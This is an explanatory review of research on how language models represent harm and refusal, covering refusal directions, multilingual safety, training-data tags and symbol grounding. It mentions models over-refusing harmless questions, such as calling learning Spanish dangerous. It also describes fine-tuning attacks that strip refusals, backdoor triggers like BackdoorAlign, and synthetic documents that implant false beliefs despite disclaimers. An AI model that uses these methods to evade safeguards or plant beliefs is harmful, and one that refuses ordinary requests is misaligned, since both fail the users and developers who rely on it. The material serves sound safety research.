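Zhao and colleagues computed separate harmfulness and refusal directions for each category of harmful request. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with those for other categories. For refusal directions, the average was 0.89. The models seem to represent different kinds of harm more distinctly than their refusals of them, which fits the stock wording of refusals.

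The differences also affected the models' judgements. The team asked Qwen2 the inversion question about harmful requests in the hate, harassment and violence category. When they subtracted that category's harmfulness direction, the model answered "No" every time. Subtracting the direction for political campaigning had this effect in only 32% of cases, and subtracting the average direction across all categories did in 52%. However, subtracting the direction for adult content also produced "No" every time, so the model's category boundaries do not match those in the collection.

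Other researchers have found refusal directions that differ much more. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) reports several independent refusal directions where earlier work had found one. The forum post *Experiments on Refusal Shape in LLMs* describes three different directions for safety-related, law-breaking and policy-related requests.

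Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, examined two categories in Gemma 2 9B. One consisted of harmful requests and the other of questions about the model's own hidden instructions. The directions that separated each category from ordinary questions had a cosine of 0.25, which puts them about 75 degrees apart. The researchers then broke the activations down into many separate features and switched off the 250 most associated with each category:

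| Features switched off | Harmful requests refused | Questions about hidden instructions refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Those for harmful requests | 55% | 100% |
| Those for hidden instructions | 95% | 35% |

Refusal in this model has at least two parts that an experimenter can weaken separately. The result shows that the model declines different kinds of question in different ways. It does not contradict the finding that refusals of different harms are alike, because a question about hidden instructions is not a request for something dangerous.

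A larger comparison supports this reading. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), Joad and colleagues computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Refusals over safety and content policy were more like one another than like refusals made because the model lacked an ability or the user had left out necessary details. The directions all differed, but steering along them had much the same effect on how often the models refused. The parts specific to a category mostly affected the style of the refusal.

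Exact angles measured from few examples deserve little weight. Khindkar and Povarova used ten harmful prompts per category, as did the forum post, and an average over ten prompts still depends heavily on the subjects of those prompts. Khindkar and Povarova also computed the direction for harmful requests with two standard methods, and the cosine between the two results was only 0.68.

Their steering results show how easily a model can use the vocabulary of danger when there is no danger. They took a direction derived from harmful requests and added it to Gemma's activations on ten questions about hidden instructions. Gemma still refused most of these, but the reason it gave changed from being a language model to preventing harm, and words and phrases typical of safety refusals rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens. Random directions of the same size produced at most 2.2. When the researchers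 instead turned up the features for harmful requests on 50 ordinary questions, the model refused eight, including one about how to learn Spanish, which it called "a complex and potentially dangerous endeavor".

### Training a model to accept harmful requests

If harm and refusal are separate, training should be able to change one and leave the other. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 examples in which the model complied with a harmful request. The models then began to accept new harmful requests, but the harm score at the end of the instruction hardly changed. (Extinction in animals is a possible parallel, since a response can fade while some of the original learning survives.)

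This suggests that the training changed how the models used information about harm but left the information in place. Developers could therefore use a monitor that reads the harm score to flag requests that the altered model accepts. However, the researchers tested only narrow fine-tuning with a few hundred examples, and longer or broader training might change the representation too.

The refusal direction also remained after fine-tuning. The team compared activations at the last marker for harmful requests that the fine-tuned model now accepted and harmless ones that it accepted. Adding the difference to the activations for harmless requests still made the model refuse them, though the effect weakened slightly with more training examples. If activations at this position reflected only whether the model would refuse, they should have been the same for both groups, because the model was about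 to comply with both.

The last marker must therefore retain some information about harm, or a tendency to refuse that the fine-tuning overrode later in processing. Zhao and colleagues present their work as proof that harm and refusal can be separated, but they allow that the two may be intertwined in other ways inside the model.

### A concept of harm or a summary of wording

A model could learn a harmfulness direction without representing what happens to the people harmed. Its training text contains many warnings, news reports and arguments about dangerous acts, and the direction could capture what such writing has in common. When the direction makes a model say that a request "could cause harm", this doesn't rule out that possibility, because the model could have learned to produce the phrase from the same text.

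The usual way of computing the direction makes this hard to rule out. *HARC* (2026) extends the method to Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, using 300 harmful prompts from AdvBench and 300 harmless ones from UltraChat, a collection of general conversations. Prompts from different sources are likely to differ in style as well as harmfulness, which is why the simple word counter in *False Sense of Security* could separate so many harmful prompts from harmless ones.

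Some information about harm is available very early in a model's processing. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), a simple classifier used the activations at the last token to sort 982 harmful prompts into ten kinds of harm. With activations from the first layer, it scored a prompt from the right category above a prompt from another category about 90% of the time. Later layers improved this only moderately. One layer can extract little of a sentence's meaning, so most of this success probably comes from the words in the prompt. Wording may be less informative about whether a request is harmful at all, since this result concerns only the kind of harm.

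The harm score that Zhao and colleagues built from requests worked less well on new types of text. They applied it to texts that OpenAI had assembled for testing content moderation. Across eight kinds of unsafe text, the score detected only 20% to 51% of the examples with Qwen2 and 25% to 53% with Llama 3. Among the hateful texts, Qwen2's score was lowest for a passage that blamed capitalism on Jews and highest for one that hoped a natural disaster would kill atheists. Adding a few examples from the new set raised detection to at least 83% in every category for both models.

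A reader with a general concept of harm would not need new examples for each type of writing. But many of these texts do not ask for anything. If the score represents the harm that could follow from helping with a request, it is unclear what score a hateful statement should get, and a low score need not be an error. The failure shows that this direction is narrower than the word "harmfulness" suggests, but not that it tracks only wording.

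*The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (2026) tries to separate harm from subject matter. It takes directions for individual harm categories in Gemma, Llama and Qwen models and examines what each one adds to a general harmfulness direction. For some categories, steering along this added part still made the models more likely to treat a prompt as harmful. For others, it mostly represented the topic. The pattern was similar across the three models, so these directions seem to combine harm and subject in proportions that depend on the category.

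### The same words with a larger dose

A better test would hold the wording fixed and change how dangerous the situation is. Anthropic's interpretability team ran one in 2026 and described it in *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*. The test used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is much larger and more capable than the open models in the other experiments.

The team first had the model process stories about people with various emotions and extracted a pattern of activations for each emotion. They then gave the model prompts, identical except for the dose, in which a user reports having taken Tylenol, a painkiller, and asks for advice. They measured the emotion patterns just before the model replied. According to Luo Lab's *How Emotions Affect LLMs*, the fear pattern grew stronger as the dose rose to unsafe levels.

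The prompts do not differ in alarming words, so a response to individual harm words cannot explain the change. The model has to combine the number with the drug, or at least respond to the number. In this respect the test resembles outcome devaluation.

A simpler explanation is that larger numbers strengthen the fear pattern whatever they measure. To check this, an experimenter could use a quantity that is safe for one medicine and dangerous for another, or state the same dose in grams and in milligrams. If the pattern followed the danger in these cases, the model would have to be relating the number to the unit and the substance. Even then, its knowledge of the danger could have come entirely from text in which people describe certain doses as overdoses.

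The experiment also did not test refusal. It measured a pattern for fear, which may not match the harmfulness direction in other models, and a user who has taken too much medicine needs advice, not a refusal. A similar test for refusal could ask for help with a procedure that is safe at one temperature or concentration and dangerous at another. If activation along the harmfulness direction and the refusal rate both changed at the dangerous value, the response would depend on more than the request's vocabulary.

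### The same danger in another language

Translating a harmful request replaces almost every word but keeps the danger, so a model that had learned only English cues should fail to recognise the translated request as harmful.

Models often refuse less reliably in languages with little text online. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) proposes that the models still represent the harm but do not act on it. It computes a harmfulness direction for each language from translated harmful and harmless prompts, tests whether the direction separates new harmful prompts from harmless ones, and then adds or removes it to see whether refusal changes.

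If this explanation is right, the separation between harm and refusal also holds in languages that developers may hardly have covered in safety training. But a direction computed separately in each language could detect that language's alarming words rather than harm. A direction computed from English prompts would be stronger evidence if it also separated harmful from harmless requests in a language such as Wolof, which shares few words with English.

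Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *AFRIGUARD*, tested what models do in ten African languages. They created realistic scenarios for each country and wrote two harmless and two harmful prompts for every scenario, so that the setting stayed the same while the user's intention changed. Native speakers checked the translations. GPT-5.6 Sol then scored the responses of ten models to the prompts in the African languages and in English, both for how well they handled the risk and for the quality of the language. These are the scores for four of the models, out of 100:

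| Model | Risk handling, African languages | Risk handling, English | Language quality, African languages | Language quality, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 97 | 99 | 86 | 99 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83 | 88 | 69 | 93 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 69 | 88 | 47 | 74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 76 | 8 | 74 |

GPT-5.6 Luna handled the risks almost equally well in both conditions. A model relying only on a list of English warning words could not do this, though a model might have learned separate cues in each language. That seems less likely for languages that are rare in training data, but OpenAI has not published the data needed to settle this.

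Llama 3.1 8B did far worse in the African languages, where its language quality fell to 8. In many cases it may not have understood the request or been able to express a suitable answer, so its failures are not simply cases of recognising a danger and helping anyway. Azime and colleagues found that weaker models often failed to help with harmful requests only because their replies were broken or incomplete. A test that counts every unhelpful reply as a refusal would treat such replies as evidence that the model recognised the danger.

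## Labels and warnings attached to training text

Most of the cues so far were words in a user's request, but developers can also label the text that a model learns from. A label is a tag or sentence indicating how the model should treat that text, such as "harmful" or "false". Some labels are strings of random characters, which mean nothing until training gives them a use. Others are plain English warnings that the model could explain in conversation. The experiments provide little evidence that the English warnings work best, as we would expect if labels worked because models understood them.

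### Random strings that mark a reliable source

A model can learn more from text that carries one random string than from text that carries another. Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, mainly with the open 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. They gave famous people random strings as invented names and fine-tuned the model on two kinds of text. "Definitions" linked an invented name to a person, such as "xyz" to Cleopatra. Separate questions and answers used only the invented name, for example to state that xyz was a queen.

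Each definition began with one of two tags. The first tag marked definitions that always agreed with the answers, and the second marked definitions that never did. For example, a definition with the second tag might link "abc" to Socrates when, according to the answers, abc had lived in the UK.

In a second stage, the model trained only on definitions of new names, each carrying one of the tags. This stage contained no questions, so the model gained nothing by treating the tags differently. It still answered later questions about those names better when their definitions had carried the reliable tag. The difference was small but clear over 20 runs with fresh names and tags. The questions did not contain the tags, so the tags must have changed how much the model learned from each definition during training.

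The size of the effect depended on how often the "reliable" tag was right. When it was right only half the time, the model ignored both tags and relied on whichever definitions fitted the answers. When it was right 95% of the time, the model relied more on false definitions with that tag than on true definitions with the other tag, even though the rest of its training data showed that the tags on those definitions were wrong.

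The two tags may have come to mean something like "this is true" and "this is false". Krasheninnikov and colleagues find this reading insightful, but they point out that nobody could have used it to predict the result. It also fits badly with a more direct test, in which they asked the model who each invented name referred to. The reliable tag again beat the unreliable one, but definitions with a third tag, first seen in the second stage, did better than both. If the reliable tag meant "true", an unfamiliar string should not have beaten it. The first stage may have taught the model to learn less from definitions with either familiar tag, and least from those with the unreliable one. The researchers say they cannot explain the result.

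The model also does not seem to store where a definition came from. With the usual word order, a probe could not identify from the model's activations which tag had introduced a name. This suggests that the tags have their effect during training, and that the model does not look up the source when it answers. The researchers found some evidence of how this could work. Training changes a model's parameters in small steps, and the step caused by a definition with the reliable tag was closer in direction to the step caused by the matching questions and answers. Learning such a definition would therefore also move the model towards the right answers.

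In a side experiment, the team skipped the first stage and used "is" and "is not" as the tags. The model did better on the "is" statements than the "is not" statements in the direct test, but not on questions about details such as where the person had lived. On those questions, random strings the model had seen as tags in training had more effect than English words it already knew.

The effect probably does not require understanding language. Among the Pythia models, it first became noticeable at about 1 billion parameters, and it also appeared in Llama 2 7B. But a much smaller model, trained from scratch only on strings and numbers, showed a weak version of it, and so did a network that classified images of digits.

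### A random string that brings back refusals

A random string can also control what a model does. When companies let customers fine-tune their models, a few harmful examples can undo the safety training. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) proposed a defence called BackdoorAlign in *Mitigating Fine-tuning based Jailbreak Attack with Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment*. Attackers sometimes train a model to misbehave whenever a secret trigger appears, and BackdoorAlign uses the same method to train a model to behave safely when the trigger appears.

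The company adds a few harmful requests with refusals to the customer's data and puts a secret string of 150 random tokens in front of each request. It later adds the same string, hidden from the customer, to every conversation. The researchers tested this on Llama 2 7B Chat after fine-tuning it on 100 harmful examples. They counted a harmful question as answered if the reply contained none of the refusal phrases on a list.

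| Added to the 100 harmful examples | String present in the test | Harmful questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | 95% |
| 11 refusals without the string | No | 35% |
| 11 refusals without the string | Yes | 33% |
| 11 refusals with the string | No | 26% |
| 11 refusals with the string | Yes | 4% |

Before the harmful fine-tuning, the model had answered 3% of the questions. The string had almost no effect on a model trained without it, so its effect came from being paired with refusals. GPT-3.5 Turbo showed the same pattern, answering 60% of the questions after training on plain refusals and 15% with the string.

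Meaningful text worked slightly less well than random tokens as the trigger. The model answered 8% of the harmful questions when the trigger was Llama 2's standard system prompt, and 7% when it was a prompt that GPT-4 had written about being helpful and harmless. Wang and colleagues suggest that random tokens are easier for a model to pick out because they are so unlike ordinary text. The gap is only about four percentage points, but the meaning of the English prompts gave them no advantage.

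With the string in place, the model refused harmful questions but still did about as well on tests of science, general knowledge and writing as it did after the harmful fine-tuning without any defence. The string therefore does not simply trigger refusal, even though it carries no information about which questions are harmful. Probably the harmful examples had left the model's information about harm intact, as in the fine-tuning experiments of Zhao and colleagues, and the string brought it back into use. This suggests that a cue with no meaning can control a response that depends on the content of a request. However, the tests contained few harmless questions that sound dangerous, so the string may also have brought back false refusals.

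### Harmfulness tags in pretraining

BackdoorAlign works on a model that has finished its main training. Developers can also label text earlier, while the model is first learning to predict language.

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak and colleagues automatically scored each sentence or line of the training text. They put a "good" marker before those that reached a threshold and a "bad" marker before the rest. The model learned to predict both kinds of text, and they prompted it with the "good" marker to get acceptable output. When they introduced the markers only after ordinary pretraining, the model's behaviour and abilities worsened noticeably over the first 100 million tokens.

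*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea with SafeLM, an open model with 1.7 billion parameters. Two automatic classifiers rated web text for risk from 0 to 5, and the researchers kept the higher rating. They then marked harmful passages in the training data by inserting the tag "potentially unsafe content".

SafeLM learns to predict this tag like any other token, so the probability it gives the tag is a running estimate of whether the text is turning harmful. A procedure called SafeBeam uses this estimate as the model writes. For example, if the tag had a probability of 0.30 after one possible continuation and 0.02 after another, SafeBeam would prefer the second. Maini and colleagues thus use their tag to detect text the model should avoid, unlike Korbak and colleagues, who used their label to tell the model what to write.

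With every safety measure in place, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 38.8% to 8.4%. This drop can't be attributed to the tag alone, because the measures also included filtering the data, rewriting harmful pages with added context (about 100 billion tokens), and adding dialogues with refusals and articles on ethics. Maini and colleagues also report a modest rise in needless refusals. They argue that tagging should start in pretraining, because when a model learns the link between tag and harm only in fine-tuning, that link tends to fail after further fine-tuning on harmless data.

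The tag tracks the classifiers' ratings, so if they rate a passage as risky because of its vocabulary, SafeLM will learn to predict the tag after that vocabulary. The first ratings came from a larger language model that had to justify each score, so the ratings probably reflect more than individual words. This could be checked by comparing the probability of the tag in passages about blowing up balloons and passages about blowing up houses.

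### Invented words that control answers

A tag in pretraining affects billions of parameters, which makes it hard to say what the model has learned about the tag itself. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, avoided this problem by adding one new word to the vocabulary of Gemma 3 4B and training only its embedding, the vector that represents the word when the model reads it.

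To train a new word for refusal, the researchers added a request such as "Give me a … answer" to ordinary questions, with the new word in the gap, and paired each question with a refusal. They trained words for six other kinds of answer in the same way, using 700 questions for each word. The rest of Gemma was frozen, so a new word could only bring out what the model could already do.

Then the researchers asked the model what each new word meant. It had seen only examples of the words in use, never descriptions of them, but it could produce definitions and synonyms. The researchers checked these with a method they call plug-in evaluation, in which they replaced the word in the prompt with the model's own account of it and measured whether the answers changed in the same way.

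In the results below, 0% is Gemma's normal behaviour and 100% is the level in the training answers:

| What the word was trained to produce | The word itself | The model's longer account | Its best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
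| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |

The model's own description of the refusal word produced answers that scored about 7.2 on a ten-point scale of refusal, compared with 8.7 for the word itself and 1.3 with neither. The model could therefore describe much of what the word did, but not all of it. The gap was larger for the word for using "like", which the model followed fully but could not describe well enough to reproduce the effect.

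A model's explanation of a trained word can shift answers in the intended direction even if a person would not recognise it as correct. Gemma offered "lack" as a synonym for the word that produced single-sentence answers. When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", the average length of Gemma's answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's median from 37 sentences to 4, although "lack" does not mean "brief" in English. Similarly, Gemma described the word for wrong answers as producing incomplete and incoherent text, which it called "a digital shrug", but the fault in the training answers was that they were wrong.

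A developer would want to know whether someone who read an account of a safety word could predict what the model would do. Plug-in evaluation shows only whether the account has the same effect on the model as the word.

The new words behaved like words in one important respect. When Hewitt and colleagues combined two of them in a request, or negated one, Gemma mostly responded appropriately. If a word only triggered a fixed response, putting "not" in front of it should make no difference. Still, the refusal word stands for a kind of answer and has no connection with danger. In training, Gemma learned to refuse ordinary questions when the request included the word.

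### Warnings that a document is false

An English warning needs no training of this kind, because the model already knows the words. It should therefore be easy to tell a model that a document is false and have it learn accordingly. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Believe It or Not*, a study of synthetic document finetuning, which is further training on machine-written documents that all assume a chosen claim is true.

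Researchers implanted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. For each claim, they trained the model on 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages. Some claims were plausible, for example that Indonesia had withdrawn its application to join the BRICS group of countries. Others were absurd to anyone with basic knowledge, for example that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

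A model that repeats a claim may not have accepted it, so Slocum and colleagues measured belief in three ways:

- They tested whether the model used the claim in tasks that did not mention it. After learning that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, for instance, it had to write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance costs.
- They put pressure on the claim. They told the model that its training had included something false and asked it to answer from common sense, or had another model argue against the claim over four turns.
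- They examined the model's activations with a probe trained on ordinary true and false statements. The claim counted as implanted only if the probe classified it as true and the correct alternative as false.

The first kind of test, a probe, serves the same purpose as spoiling a rat's food because it checks for something that behaviour might hide. Anthropic explains that if a probe classifies the false claims as false, this would suggest that the model still represents them that way, whatever it outputs. A stricter probe, tested on Llama 3.1 8B, could tell most implanted falsehoods from true statements, but it may have been partly detecting the surprised tone of the synthetic documents.

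Without any warning, the documents implanted most of the claims firmly, though models often abandoned the absurd ones under scrutiny. The researchers then added disclaimers. A short one stated that the document was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. A longer one also summarised the claims and identified the untrue parts. Another described the document as a fake from "Makebelievistan".

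When asked whether they could trust these documents, the models easily identified the disclaimers and classed the contents as false, but training on the documents implanted the beliefs anyway. The disclaimers weakened belief in the absurd claims but had little or no effect on the plausible ones. The pattern was the same when the warning appeared in a conversation, in either the user's message or the reply. The warnings therefore failed where they were most needed, since a plausible claim, unlike an absurd one, may not conflict with anything else the model has learned.

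Other signs of unreliability also had little effect. Replacing the experts and institutions in the documents with well-known real ones, or removing them, made no difference to belief. First training the model on 40,000 paraphrases of an article that described the whole method made no difference either.

This seems to conflict with the results of Krasheninnikov and colleagues, whose model did learn less from an unreliable source. But in their first training stage, definitions with the unreliable tag led to wrong predictions elsewhere in the training data. In the disclaimer experiment, all the synthetic documents supported the claim, so accepting it helped the model predict the next document. One could test this explanation by first training a model on documents with disclaimers, along with other texts that contradict those documents' claims. If the model then learned less from new documents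 with disclaimers, the original result would reflect a lack of practice in using the warning rather than a failure to understand it.

### Reading a warning and learning from one

A model that recognises a warning when it reads a document can still learn the document's claims, because reading and learning involve different probabilities:

Training raises: P(claim | warning and earlier text)

The belief tests measure: P(claim | question)

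A warning in the prompt can affect the model's answer. During training, the warning is also in the model's context, but the model is trained only to predict the text that follows. That text presents the claim as true, so training makes the claim more likely after the warning. The model uses the same parameters to answer later questions without the warning, and nothing in the training stops the claim from becoming more likely in those answers too.

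A model could in principle learn to expect the claim only after a warning. Slocum and colleagues found a similar effect on a different behaviour. Models trained on synthetic documents tend to bring up the implanted subject in unrelated conversations, and they did so less often when each training document was preceded by a short tag that the model was not trained to produce. The tag hardly weakened the model's belief in the implanted claim.

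Only one approach kept the model from believing any of the claims. The team trained it on conversations instead of documents and began each one with an instruction that listed the claims, stated that they were false and told the model to pretend they were true. This worked even when the instruction was removed after training. Similar instructions at the top of documents kept the model from believing the absurd claims, but it still believed some of the others.

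Slocum and colleagues suggest that the model learned the claims as part of a role, which left its ordinary truthful behaviour unchanged. A simpler explanation may be that the instruction already contained the claims, so the model could produce the right replies by reading them there, largely without storing them. This is probably not the whole explanation, because the longer disclaimers also summarised the claims, yet the model still learned the plausible ones. Training on conversations that list the claims without asking the model to pretend would help distinguish the two explanations.

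In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on documents about many false claims. They put each claim in a "facts" tag in the prompt, without asking the model to pretend. In trial runs at the lowest of three learning rates, the model's belief in the claims rose only when the claim was in the prompt. At the two higher rates, it rose without the prompt as well. So putting a claim in the prompt during training can sometimes stop a model from storing it, but this depends on how strongly the training changes the model.

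Their main aim was to make a model treat a claim in its prompt like something it had learned. The original Qwen3-8B often went along with a false claim in the tag but named the prompt as its source. In one test, it followed the claim in 30% of its answers, but it did so without mentioning the prompt in only 8% of its answers. Naming the source is a sensible way to handle a doubtful statement, but the model can do this only because the statement is in its prompt. A model that has learned a claim from thousands of documents has no such source to point to and states the claim as fact.

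Training on more claims made this difference smaller. When asked simple questions about claims it had never seen, the original model acted on the claim without citing the prompt 9% of the time. The rate rose to 65% after training on documents about 100 claims, and to 86% after training on 10,000. The trained model was still easier to persuade to abandon a claim than models trained on documents about that claim alone.

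Sutradhar and Roger also looked for hidden doubt by translating activations in the model's middle layers into the words those activations make more likely. When the original model processed a false claim, words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared more often than they did without a claim. In the trained model, a false claim in the tag produced no more of these words than a true one. False statements elsewhere in the prompt still produced some, so the tag reduced signs of doubt, whereas a warning would increase them. The researchers had included true claims in the training to keep the tag from becoming a sign of falsehood.

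## Whether words learned from text can refer to things

Philosophers disagree about whether a word learned only from text refers to anything. When a language model refuses to help someone poison a neighbour's dog, for example, the word "poison" seems to refer to something that could kill the dog, even though the model may have learned the word only from text. For safety, the disagreement matters mainly where the rival views lead us to expect different behaviour.

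A request for advice on treating a poison ivy rash is harmless, even though it contains the word "poison". But it would be dangerous to provide a dog biscuit recipe that uses birch sugar, because birch sugar is another name for xylitol, a sweetener that people can eat but that can kill a dog. That request contains no alarming word.

### A dictionary with no way out

Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, imagined someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each entry leads only to more Chinese characters, never to the things they stand for. Harnad thought a computer program that manipulates symbols by rules is in the same position, and that its symbols have meaning only for the people who read them.

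His solution was to connect some of the symbols to perception. The system would need some representations that preserve the shape of what reaches its senses, and others that pick out the features distinguishing one kind of thing from another. It could then learn the remaining symbols from descriptions that use the connected ones. For example, someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn "zebra" by being told that a zebra is a horse with stripes.

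People can learn what "poison" means without swallowing any, because others can explain it using words like "eat", "sick" and "die", which they already connect to things they have seen or felt. A model trained only on text has no such words to start from, so on Harnad's view "poison" means nothing to it, even if it refuses requests sensibly. Its refusals could still be right, because a large enough dictionary might contain everything a model needs to sort requests correctly.

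### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller argue in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that a system that learns only from the form of language cannot learn its meaning. They use "form" for things such as marks or sounds, and "meaning" for the relation between form and something outside language, especially what a speaker intends to communicate.

In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two people on separate islands exchange messages through an undersea cable, and an octopus taps the cable. The octopus is extremely good at finding patterns but has never seen anything the messages describe. It later cuts the cable and starts answering one of the islanders in the other's place. It can manage small talk, but when the islander reports that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, it has no useful advice because it has never connected the words "bear" and "stick"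 with actual bears and sticks.

An octopus that had seen people refuse many requests about poison could learn to refuse the next one. But it could not know that birch sugar belongs in the same group unless someone had said so on the cable.

In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, an octopus that has learned language only from two people's messages can't help one of them fend off a bear. The example is vivid, but it depends on how little the octopus has read. Language models learn from far more text, including survival guides and vets' warnings about xylitol. If a model gives good advice about bears, Bender and Koller can reply that it has only seen more linguistic form. That may be right, but then we can't use their argument to predict which requests the model will get wrong.

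### Meaning as a role among concepts

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, question whether meaning needs a link to things. They argue that a concept gets much of its meaning from its role, that is, its relations to other concepts. This helps explain how a word like "unicorn" can have meaning although there are no unicorns.

The role of "poison" includes the facts that swallowing poison causes illness, the dose matters, an antidote may help and poisoning a person is a crime. A model whose internal states are related in these ways would have much of the concept without any experience of poison. If "poison" led only to refusal, the model would have almost none of it. Piantadosi and Hill conclude that nobody can tell which is the case from the training data or the architecture, because that depends on how the internal states relate to one another.

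One objection is that relations alone do not determine what a concept is about. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that it is easy to find some mapping between two structured sets, so a matching structure is not enough for one set to represent the other. For example, a pattern of relations that fits poisons might also fit something else.

For everyday objects, the patterns seem more distinctive than this suggests. Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, describe an experiment by Schnaus and colleagues, who tried to match a vision model's representations of ten kinds of object with a language model's representations of their names. They used no labelled pairs, only the similarities within each set. There are about 3.6 million ways to pair ten names with ten kinds of object, yet the best fit paired up to 100% of them correctly. A classifier based on the same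 idea correctly labelled 51% of the images in a standard collection, compared with 10% for guessing.

So relations learned from text can narrow down what a word applies to, at least among ten categories. Ramidi and Scharp warn against drawing strong conclusions from the shared structure, because it might come from the methods that produce the representations, the way human brains process information, or conditions on Earth that shaped all the data.

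### Correct definitions and wrong uses

A model can also have part of a concept's role without the rest. Mancoridis and colleagues (2025) call one form of this "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages that Potemkin supposedly built. A model correctly answers questions that would show understanding in a person, then makes mistakes that no person who understood the concept would make.

In their best-known example, GPT-4o correctly explained a rhyme scheme in which alternate lines rhyme. When asked to complete a poem in that scheme, it supplied a word that did not rhyme, but it recognised the mistake when asked about the word. The researchers found similar failures in several models, with concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models could usually define a concept but often failed to recognise, produce or correctly edit examples of it.

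Exams can test people's understanding by asking for definitions because a person who defines a concept well can usually apply it. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that it is unsafe to assume the same of models, which may misunderstand concepts in ways people don't.

A model might therefore define "poison" correctly, state that xylitol is poisonous to dogs, and still write the biscuit recipe. On Piantadosi and Hill's view, such a model would have an incomplete or incoherent concept, because the relations that support its definition would not affect how the model uses it. The experiment tested models from 2025 and earlier, so newer ones may make fewer of these mistakes, but it is still a good reason to test directly how a model handles the recipe.

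### What has to be true for a model to refer

Coelho Mollo and Millière call the modern version of Harnad's question the vector grounding problem, because language models compute with vectors, not with symbols and explicit rules. They argue that a model's internal states can refer to things even if it has learned only from text. To do this, they first separate five kinds of grounding, which for the word "poison" would look like this:

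| Kind of grounding | What it connects "poison" to |
|---|---|
| Referential | Poison itself |
| Sensorimotor | A remembered sight, smell or taste |
| Relational | Other words, such as "toxic" and "antidote" |
| Communicative | What a speaker and a listener agree to mean by it |
| Epistemic | An entry in a store of knowledge, such as a list of toxic substances |

Only referential grounding connects a representation to things in the world. The other four kinds connect one representation to another and leave open how the second gets its meaning. Harnad's solution has the same problem, because a remembered smell is also a representation, and we still need to explain what makes it a memory of poison.

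Coelho Mollo and Millière set two conditions for a state to refer to something. The first is that the state must carry information about its referent through a chain of causes, which can be long. For example, poisons made people ill, people wrote about it, and models learned from what they wrote. Most people who talk about enriched uranium know of it only through a similar chain, and we do not doubt that they are talking about uranium.

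The second condition concerns history. A heart has the function of pumping blood because past hearts that pumped helped animals survive. In the same way, an internal state has the function of carrying information about poison if evolution, learning or training preserved it because it carried that information. A state with this function can still misrepresent the situation by becoming active when there is no poison.

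The history condition is harder for language models to meet, because pretraining rewards only predicting text. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that prediction may sometimes be enough, most plausibly in narrow formal settings. For example, a model that learns to predict legal moves in a board game can develop states that track the position of the pieces, and experiments indicate that these states affect the model's output.

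They rely more on later training, in which people compare two answers and mark the better one. If people prefer the more accurate answer, an answer's success depends on facts about the world. Training then strengthens internal states that helped produce accurate answers about poison by carrying information about it, and those states acquire the function of carrying that information.

A model that refuses on reading "poison" could still be relying on a state that detects the word or one that detects danger. Suppose training includes 100 harmful requests with the word and no harmless ones. Either state would produce 100 correct refusals, so training would reward both equally. Now add 100 harmless requests that contain "poison". The word detector would refuse all 200 requests and be right about only half, while the danger detector would be right about all of them. The training history must include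 the harmless requests to support the claim that the model's refusals depend on a state whose function is to track danger.

Harmlessness is also hard to check. The people who compare answers judge a possible harm from the text, without seeing whether it happens. Training could therefore select a state that tracks what looks alarming to them rather than what causes harm. Coelho Mollo and Millière allow for something like this when they suggest that models' representations may be "alien", tracking features that matter for reward without dividing up the world as people do.

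Wojciech Kryszak, a reader of Coelho Mollo and Millière's blog post, objects that the conditions are too easy to meet. Engineers also tune the internal states of simple controllers, such as those that hold an oven at a set temperature, because those states guide successful behaviour. If an oven controller represents temperature, it is unclear what is special about a language model. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept the comparison, since they say that a system can have states with content without having a mind or understanding language. But a model could refer to poison in this sense and still be a poor judge of when to refuse.

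### Borrowed meaning

In *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) argue that models get around the grounding problem without solving it. People experience the world and write about it, and models use content that people have already connected to the world.

Their mathematical framework compares what a model's answer claims with what people could have concluded:

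P_AI(*h*) ⊆ P_human(*h*)

Here *h* is a user's situation, including what they know and want to find out. P_human(*h*) is the set of claims that an ideally informed person could draw from reliable human writing, and P_AI(*h*) is the set of claims that a person reads in the model's answer. The answer is sound if every claim in P_AI(*h*) is also in P_human(*h*).

For the dog owner, the human set includes "xylitol is dangerous for dogs". An answer that made only that claim would be sound but incomplete. It would be unsound if it added that baking makes xylitol safe. A sound answer can still be false, because the model may repeat an error found in reliable human sources.

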